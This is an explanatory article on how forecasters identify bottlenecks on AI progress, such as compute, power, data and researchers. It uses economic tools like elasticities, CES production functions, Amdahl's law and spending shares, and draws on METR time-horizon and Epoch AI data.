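# Bottlenecks on AI progress: how forecasters identify them and combine several at once

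## What is a bottleneck on AI progress?

A bottleneck on AI progress is an input whose shortage holds back the development of more capable AI, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The usual candidates are computer chips, electric power, money, training data and skilled researchers. In recent years most of these have grown together, and AI has improved quickly. Forecasters who extend this trend assume the inputs will continue to grow together, so anyone who doubts that one of them will keep up has to estimate how much the shortage would slow AI progress.

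The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by having it make predictions about vast amounts of text and other data, while a procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve those predictions. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks. All of this training requires an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation).

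### From chips to capability

Money pays for chips and for the buildings and electricity that keep them running, which together provide computing power, or compute. Developers combine compute with data and algorithms (the methods for designing and training a model) to produce a trained model. Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of changes and running experiments to find out which ones work, and these experiments also need compute.

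Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this chain as a set of production functions, which are rules for calculating the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. In these functions, an AI model's capability depends on training compute, data and the current state of the algorithms. How fast the algorithms improve depends on researchers, AI systems that help with research, and the compute used to run those systems and the experiments. So a company that loses a tenth of its training compute gets a weaker model this year, while one that loses a tenth of its researchers can still train the same model this year but falls further behind the longer its methods improve at the slower pace. Better models also feed back into the chain by helping with research and earning revenue that buys more chips.

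Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training of a model, experimental compute goes into testing ideas before or beside that final run, and inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for research inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, if "experiment" covers all training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to running AI systems as researchers.

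A shortage of training compute limits the next model directly, however good the ideas behind it. A shortage of experimental compute slows the supply of ideas and makes it less reliable. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. A lab that can run only small tests will therefore pick some improvements that don't work at scale. A shortage of inference compute could leave a lab with a model that is able to do research but too few chips to run it in useful numbers.

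The same chips can often do more than one of these jobs, so a lab that is short of compute for one job can move chips from another. With its 2024 split, OpenAI could in theory have doubled the compute for its final training runs by cutting the compute for experiments by a ninth. Saying that "compute is the bottleneck" is therefore incomplete without saying which use of compute is limited.

### Binding and slack

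A limit *binds* if relaxing it slightly would speed progress. If it would not, the limit is *slack*. Suppose a data centre has 120,000 chips but only enough power to run 100,000. Power binds, and the chip supply is slack because an extra chip would sit idle with the 20,000 that already lack power. Extra power helps until all 120,000 chips are running. Once there is more power than those chips can use, power is slack and the chip supply binds.

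Most inputs are less clear-cut than this, and economists use elasticity to describe the cases in between. The elasticity of an output $Y$ with respect to an input $X$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that a one per cent change in $X$ causes, with the other inputs held fixed:

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

If the elasticity stays at 0.5, four times the input gives twice the output. In the data centre, the elasticity of working compute is 1 with respect to power and 0 with respect to chips. (The elasticity of *substitution* is a different quantity, which describes how easily one input can replace another.) Elasticities can change as inputs grow, so an input that once helped a great deal can stop helping.

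### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement, and it doubles when the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a lab's training compute grows 4-fold while its algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on 12 times the old compute. The gain would have been 3-fold without the added compute and 4-fold without the better algorithms. Because the factors multiply, forecasters usually count growth in doublings, which can be added. Here compute supplied 2 doublings and algorithms about 1.6, so compute accounts for roughly 56% of the growth.

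The idea has two complications. First, researchers' usual estimates of "algorithmic" efficiency also include gains from better training data, which the Epoch AI essay argues may account for most of the improvement. Second, the multiplication is accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge models, which is not always true.

### Two yardsticks of progress

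Effective compute is still an input to AI progress. To see whether a bottleneck has slowed that progress, forecasters need to measure what models can do, and two measures are widely used.

The first is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from a second or so to 30 hours of work. They timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for the probability of success:

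$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half when its argument is zero. The success rate is therefore 50% when $t = h$, and $h$ is called the time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes, with a doubling time of about seven months over that period. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about a working week and the doubling time was around 3.6 months. The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long the AI spends on it or how long it can work unattended.

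The main weakness is that the tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their set, although performance on those tasks improved at a similar pace. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focused on abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

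The size of the gap in ordinary work is harder to say. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the extrapolated horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may come from who was timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer a day can take an insider an hour, so a horizon based on insiders' times will look much shorter.

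Estimates of any single model's horizon are also imprecise. In March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The rate of growth is less uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler, found that errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

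Even so, some doublings are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. So a slowdown in the chart could reflect a bottleneck in inputs or just a range of tasks where difficulty rises faster.

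The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, built from many benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. A single benchmark is useful only for a while: early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model $m$ scores

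$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Their procedure searched for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through others that overlap with both.

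The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The index's main weakness is that it combines many skills into one number and covers only skills that benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which raises the index more than general ability.

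The horizon and the index both lean towards work that a computer can check, which is also the work that developers find easiest to train for. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in capabilities, the metrics that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics. So if both measures speed up together, that is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would give. A shortage that mainly held back AI's judgement, such as a lack of training data for tasks with no checkable answer, could severely limit progress for some time before either measure showed it.

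### Why past contributions mislead

Whether an input is a bottleneck depends on what a little more of it would do for progress now. Compute supplied 56% of the growth in the example above, but that does not show that compute is the bottleneck, because the figure is an average over a past period and depends heavily on which inputs happened to grow. An input that did not grow contributed nothing to past growth, and may be the tightest limit now because it did not grow.

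Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the process that produced the past gains is not the one that now limits progress. In their example, training requires two processes, each of which initially uses 50 units of compute. Researchers then reduce the first process's use to 5 units, which lowers the total from 100 units to 55. All of that gain came from the first process, but a further 1% reduction in its compute use would lower the total by only about 0.09%, compared with about 0.9% for a 1% reduction in the second. Even if the first process needed no compute at all, training would still use 50 units.

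Growth accounting can credit progress to the wrong input. The Epoch AI essay discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Its advantage grew because the training runs got bigger, without any new invention. Attributing the whole improvement to algorithms will overstate how much progress algorithms can produce if compute stops growing.

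### What "dominates" can mean

People who ask which bottleneck dominates may be asking any of three questions, which often have different answers: which limit is holding back progress, which limit would be most valuable to relax, or which uncertainty affects the forecast most.

In the data centre example, where power binds, the owner could buy power for the 20,000 idle chips, which would raise compute by 20%, or spend the same sum on research that raises algorithmic efficiency by 50%. Both limits bind, since easing either would help, but research is the better purchase. The ranking depends on prices and on how far each improvement can go before another limit binds. It also depends on time, because power that takes five years to connect won't help next year's model.

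A forecaster looking at the same site wants to know which input adds the most uncertainty. Signed contracts may show that compute will grow by almost exactly 20% next year, while algorithmic efficiency might rise anywhere from 2 to 10 times. Effective compute then grows by between 2.4 and 12 times, and nearly all of that spread comes from the uncertainty about algorithms. Better information about power would hardly narrow the forecast, even though power is a binding limit. Real estimates can be even less certain. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain in efficiency at about 6 times, but their results ranged from no gain to 50 times. An input that isn't limiting progress today can also add uncertainty. If data is plentiful now but might run out in two years or in ten, a ten-year forecast may still depend heavily on when it does.

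## Do several shortages add up, multiply or hide one another?

Suppose a shortage of compute alone would slow AI research by a quarter, and so would a shortage of researchers alone. If both happen at once, research could slow by a half (the losses add up), by 44% (they multiply, since three quarters of three quarters is about 56%) or by only a quarter (one shortage hides the other). The outcome depends mainly on how easily each input can replace the other.

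### Three ways to combine inputs

The strictest case is fixed proportions. If every experiment needs one researcher and one unit of compute, the number of experiments is the smaller of the two quantities:

$$Y = \min(X_1, X_2)$$

The data centre with 120,000 chips and power for 100,000 follows this rule.

The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool of economics, multiplies the inputs instead:

$$Y = X_1^{a}\,X_2^{1-a}$$

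Here $a$ is the elasticity of output with respect to $X_1$, and it doesn't change with the amount of $X_1$. With $a = 0.5$, doubling $X_1$ raises output by 41%, whether $X_2$ is scarce or plentiful.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function contains both of these as special cases:

$$Y = \left(a\,X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

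The weight $a$ sets the importance of the first input, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution (in the time-horizon formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic curve). The function approaches the minimum of the two inputs as $\sigma$ approaches 0, Cobb-Douglas as $\sigma$ approaches 1, and a weighted sum as $\sigma$ grows without limit. In a weighted sum, either input can completely replace the other.

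*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this function to AI research, with compute and labour as the inputs. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher when $\sigma$ is 0.5, twice as much when it is 1 and four times as much when it is 2. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates run from about zero to 2.6, depending on how they count compute.

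### A worked example

The table shows an illustration with two equally weighted inputs. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if one input halves | Product of the two separate effects | Output if both halve | Output if one rises tenfold | Output if both rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 10 |
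| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 10 |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 10 |
| $\sigma$ unlimited | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 10 |

A forecaster can multiply the separate effects and get the right answer only in the Cobb-Douglas row ($\sigma = 1$). When the inputs are complements, multiplying overstates the loss. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the first halving cuts output by 33% and the second cuts what is left by 25%. With $\sigma$ near 0 the second halving has no further effect. When the inputs are substitutes, multiplying understates the loss, because the first shortage makes the lab rely more on the other input, which then runs short too. At $\sigma = 2$ the first halving cuts output by 27% and the second cuts what is left by 31%. With perfect substitutes the losses add, so each halving removes a quarter of the original output and the two together remove half.

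Testing one input at a time can also mislead when the inputs are strong complements. If $\sigma$ is near 0 and compute and research labour have both fallen by half, restoring only one of them adds almost nothing to output. A forecaster who tested each separately could conclude that neither shortage matters, although together they have halved output.

The same interaction applies when shortages are relieved. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a tenfold increase in one input raises output only 1.8-fold, but a tenfold increase in the second then raises it another 5.5-fold. Both inputs start with an elasticity of 0.5, but after the first increase the abundant input's elasticity is 0.09 and the scarce one's is 0.91, so nearly all further progress has to come from the scarce input. At $\sigma = 2$, the abundant input's elasticity rises to 0.76 instead, and a lab could do quite well by expanding that input alone.

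The "both" columns are the same in every row because this version of the function has constant returns to scale, so halving every input halves the output. Research may not work that way, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Half the researchers with half the compute might therefore produce more than half the progress. Other relationships in AI take a different form. For example, the standard formula for a language model's training error adds one penalty for too small a model and another for too little data.

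### Shortages that appear later

When inputs are needed in fixed proportions, an input that is in surplus now can still determine the forecast. A teaching calculator from Stanford lets users set yearly growth rates for chips, memory, energy and networks, and assumes that usable compute grows at the slowest of these rates. That assumption is a natural first guess, but it is right only if all the inputs are limiting at the start. The calculator's makers call it a toy, and its default rates are not evidence of real growth rates.

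Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and enough power for 200,000. Its chip supply grows by 45% a year and its power supply by 15%. The calculator's rule would put the growth of compute at 15% a year. Compute would actually grow by 45% a year for about three years, until the company had roughly 305,000 chips and just enough power to run them, and by 15% a year after that. Data from those first three years would show fast growth and no effect from power. A forecaster therefore needs to know the level of each input as well as its growth rate.

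### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on the gains from running parts of a program in parallel. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $k$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

A research project might take 90 days of programming followed by 10 days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the programming 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100, a 9.2-fold speed-up. Waiting then makes up 92% of the project, up from 10%. Even instant programming would only make the project ten times as fast, so any speed-up beyond that has to come from shortening the wait.

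### Weak links in the economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones make a similar argument about whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat output as a CES combination of many tasks with $\sigma$ below 1, so every task is essential. They call this a "weak link" production function because the tasks with the least output hold back the total. They connect it with the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while slow-improving sectors take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

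This Baumol effect can persist even when machines do almost all tasks. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy approaches full automation but grows at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much an economy could gain from *unlimited* output on some of its tasks. Divide the tasks into group 1, which AI makes unlimited, and group 2, which stays as it is:

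$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = a\,X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the first term falls to zero as $X_1$ grows without limit. In a competitive market, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of total costs. If group 1 had a cost share of $s$, the right-hand side shrinks to $1-s$ times its old value, and solving for output gives

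$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

In the two-input example, $s = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, so the ceiling is 2. The tenfold increase had already reached 1.8.

The next table applies the formula to four cases. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third. The other two cases are from a hypothetical economy of 20 equally costly tasks.

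| Tasks with unlimited output | Output at $\sigma = 0.3$ | Output at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output at $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| 17 tasks of 20 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 296 |
| 19 tasks of 20 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer $\sigma = 0.3$, which makes the gains look very small. Unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by 19% (their draft prints 18%). Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

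The table also shows how heavily the conclusion depends on $\sigma$. For cognitive work, raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 19% to 240%. Two kinds of evidence support a low value. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find elasticities below 1, and the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. Computers' share of US business income has also fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is consistent with computers and other inputs being complements, since the price of computing fell by more than enough to offset the growth in quantity. But both kinds of evidence describe the whole economy, so they are weak evidence for the value inside an AI lab.

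Another problem is that the software row covers only work that software already does. If cheap software lets machines take over tasks that people do now, $s$ rises, and the gain moves down the table. Jones and Tonetti's own history suggests that most growth comes from automating new tasks. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have missed at least 87% of its later productivity growth. This figure is shaky because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

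### How quickly do the weak links disappear?

A ceiling on the gains matters less if machines keep taking over the tasks that create it. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

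In the slower simulation, the three endings (full automation, almost full automation and a permanent set of human tasks) look almost the same for 75 years. A forecaster therefore can't tell from past growth whether a permanent weak link lies ahead. The table's last row shows roughly how much that matters. With $\sigma = 0.3$, unlimited output on 19 of the 20 tasks raises the total only 3.6-fold, and automating the last task removes that limit.

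Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute how soon automation will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040 in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. The blog's author expects at least 30%, because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

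On the other side, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points to limits that automating tasks will not remove. AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and governments take time to change. (The blog's author edits the journal that published Jones's essay.)

These are forecasts of GDP, and AI capability could grow much faster than GDP. But the same structure applies to AI progress, because a lab's research also consists of many tasks, and the ones that AI does badly could hold back the rest.

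### More time to adapt

People can reorganise their work around a shortage if they have enough time, so $\sigma$ is usually larger over several years than over several weeks. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and 100 researchers, and each result takes one unit of compute and one researcher. If half the compute disappears, the lab gets 50 results and 50 researchers have nothing to do. Suppose the researchers then develop a second method that uses smaller, more carefully chosen experiments and needs half as much compute per result but twice as many researchers. By using both methods, the lab can get about 67 results. The loss is what $\sigma = 0$ would give before the second method is developed, and what $\sigma = 0.5$ would give afterwards.

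Jones and Tonetti's model has the same feature. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is greater than the one between tasks, because firms can respond to high wages by moving tasks from people to machines. This weakens the weak-link argument for long forecasts but doesn't refute it, because the elasticities Jones and Tonetti cite already allow for some of this shift and are still below 1. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling on gains from cognitive work from 19% to 50%, and only an elasticity of 1 or more removes the ceiling.

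Forecasters can't assume that every shortage gets easier to bear with time, because adaptation can also run out. A lab that loses compute may keep its research going for a few months by using chips that had been serving customers. The shortage then looks mild at first, but the lost revenue will reduce what the lab can buy next year.

### One shortage can cause another

The worked example treats each input's level as given. In practice, a shortage of one input can reduce the supply of another. With $\sigma = 1$, a lab that loses half its compute keeps 71% of its research output. If its models then fall behind and lower revenue forces it to lay off half its researchers, output falls to 50%. The compute shortage has then reduced output by 50% in total, compared with the 29% that the formula gives for compute alone.

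The opposite mistake is to count one shortage twice. Companies that can't get power for new chips will order fewer chips. If power and chip deliveries are both at half the expected level for this reason, compute will also be at half, because the chips that arrive are just enough to use the available power. A forecaster who multiplies the two shortages would wrongly predict a quarter. If power suddenly becomes plentiful later, the chip shortage will still hold compute back until chip makers have expanded again.

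The links described here would exist even if every quantity were known exactly, so they are separate from the probability that two shortages happen together.

### Relief through shared resources

Removing one bottleneck can ease another if both use the same people or machines. This explains why Amdahl's law and the minimum rule appear to conflict. If half the tasks in a project become instant, the project can run twice as fast under Amdahl's law but no faster under the minimum rule. The results differ because the time saved goes to the remaining tasks under Amdahl's law, while the minimum rule, as used above, leaves the quantity of the other input unchanged.

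Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this movement of labour into a model of AI research. When AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, the researchers concentrate on the others. With $L$ researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

$$L\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

As $\sigma$ approaches 0, this becomes $L/(1-\alpha)$, which is Amdahl's limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and half the tasks automated, the limit is four times the original output. It would be only twice the original output if the researchers had stayed at their old tasks.

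The same point applies to the 19% gain from unlimited cognitive work. That calculation leaves output on all other tasks unchanged, so the people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, half of all labour goes to cognitive work. If everyone displaced could do the remaining human tasks equally well, labour on those tasks would double, and the gain would be about 48% by the same formula. Many could not switch that easily, so the gain would probably be between 19% and 48%.

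The gain from automation is also limited because a fixed stock of chips must cover every task that AI takes over. Suppose a lab's chips can run enough AI systems to do three times the work of its human researchers, and $\sigma = 0.5$. In Tadepalli's model, automating half the tasks triples research output, and automating three quarters of them quadruples it. Automating the rest adds nothing, because the total supply of labour, human and artificial, is only four times what the lab started with. AI's abilities are then no longer the bottleneck, and the lab needs more chips or AI systems that use them more efficiently.

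### Delays in series and in parallel

Some constraints reduce the amount of an input, and others only delay it. Delays add up when steps run in series, with each one waiting for the one before it to finish. If the steps can run in parallel, at the same time, the total time is that of the longest step.

A data centre might need a year for permits, followed by three years for the grid connection and two for building work, which can proceed at the same time. Chips ordered at the start of the project arrive after 18 months. The site opens after four years, one for permits and three for the connection. Faster chip deliveries or faster building would not help. Cutting the connection time by two years would save only one, because the building work would still take two years.

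When parallel delays are uncertain in length, the expected wait can be longer than the average length of each delay. Suppose two independent steps run at the same time, and each is equally likely to take two years or four. Each takes three years on average, but the project has to wait for the slower one, which takes four years 75% of the time. The average wait is therefore 3.5 years.

A delay and a slowdown also have very different long-run effects. Suppose effective compute would have grown fourfold each year. A single one-year delay leaves it at a quarter of its expected level from then on. If growth instead falls permanently to twofold a year, compute is at half its expected level after one year, a quarter after two years (the same as with the delay), and one thirty-second after five.

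## How can a forecaster tell which constraint is binding?

Whether a constraint is binding depends on what would happen if it were relaxed. Nobody can observe that directly, so forecasters infer it from supply projections, prices, company accounts, old models and the judgement of people who run research. Each kind of evidence relies on an assumption that can fail, sometimes just when an input is scarcest. A randomised experiment inside an AI company would be the most direct test, but also the most expensive.

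### Headroom

Headroom is the surplus of an input's projected supply over the projected need for it. If supply $Q$ grows by a factor $q$ each year and need $N$ grows by a larger factor $n$, the surplus lasts for

$$t = \frac{\log(Q/N)}{\log(n/q)}$$

years. A forecaster works out $t$ for each input and expects the input with the shortest time to bind first.

When the two growth rates are close, small errors in either can shift the predicted date by years. Suppose developers could gather ten times as many chips as the largest training run now uses, and the compute in the largest run grows fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, in which case the surplus would last 12 years. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold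 a year since 2024. If capacity grew at that rate, the surplus would last 5 years.

Forecasters usually project need by extending a past trend, but developers can depart from that trend. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, since a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the limit could slow that growth considerably. Developers could compensate with more chips if they can increase the number in each run by an extra factor of 1.4 a year.

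### Prices and queues

If buyers want more of an input than suppliers can provide, its price should rise, or buyers should have to wait. Forecasters can use this to test for a shortage only if prices and waiting times respond to current demand. A lab that fixed its chip rental price two years ago pays the same today even if new buyers pay double. A rising chip price also doesn't show that research is short of chips, because chatbot users may be driving the demand.

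To estimate how long a new project will wait in a queue, a forecaster needs to know both the queue's length and how fast it moves. A new project waits two years for a grid connection if 100 projects are ahead of it and 50 connect each year, but only one year if 200 are ahead of it and 200 connect each year. The queue may also overstate demand, because a developer who applies for power at five sites but intends to build at only one adds five projects to it.

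Queues are more useful for finding the slow stage of a process, because work piles up in front of it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from analysis and computation towards physical experiments and checking. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

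A backlog can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a group used to produce and test 10 hypotheses a month, and with AI it produces 15 and tests 12. It gets 20% more results while its backlog grows by 3 a month. Some of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing, since AI makes them easy to produce. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how much a faster laboratory would be worth, though it is decent evidence of where the queue is. In AI research, the equivalent would be a growing list of experiments waiting for chips.

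### Spending shares

A company's accounts can reveal elasticities, on the assumption that it spends its money well. Suppose a lab buys inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ at prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and wants to reach a given level of research effort $R$ as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, an extra dollar must add the same amount of effort whichever input it buys. Otherwise the lab could save money by moving a dollar from one input to another. So for every input,

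$$p_i = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

where $\mu$ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying both sides by $X_i$ gives spending on that input. The input's elasticity is $\varepsilon_i = \frac{X_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$, so this spending equals $\mu R\,\varepsilon_i$. Dividing by total spending gives the input's share:

$$S_i = \frac{\mu R\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \mu R\,\varepsilon_j} = \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \varepsilon_j}$$

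The factor $\mu R$ cancels because it is the same for every input. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add up to 1, so each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues assume constant returns. This does not restrict the model, because research effort has no natural unit and any diminishing returns can be included later, in the step that converts effort into better algorithms.

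Epoch AI has compiled figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Compute made up 75% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, which suggests that 1% more compute would raise research effort by about 0.7%, and 1% more staff by about 0.3%. These estimates are rough because the staff figures include people who do no research, and the compute figures include final training runs, which are not an input to research.

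The derivation fails when suppliers ration an input. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on chips and $40 million on researchers, and would gladly pay twice the price for more chips, but its supplier has none to sell. The equation for chips becomes

$$p_1 + \lambda = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the premium the lab would pay for one more unit. Valued at what they are worth to the lab, the chips come to $120 million out of $160 million. Their elasticity is 0.75, although the accounts show a share of 60%. The method therefore understates the importance of chips most when chips are hardest to get.

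Inferring the constraint from spending shares also fails if inputs work only in fixed proportions. A lab may spend 70% of its money on compute, yet extra compute alone would add nothing. Companies make mistakes too, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a firm doesn't minimise its costs, its spending shares still show what it *believes* each input is worth. This is weaker but still useful evidence.

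### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI's estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024 is reconstructed from financial figures. Press reports described documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. They gave $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The 10% could therefore easily be 5% or 20%, but final runs would be a small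 minority in either case.

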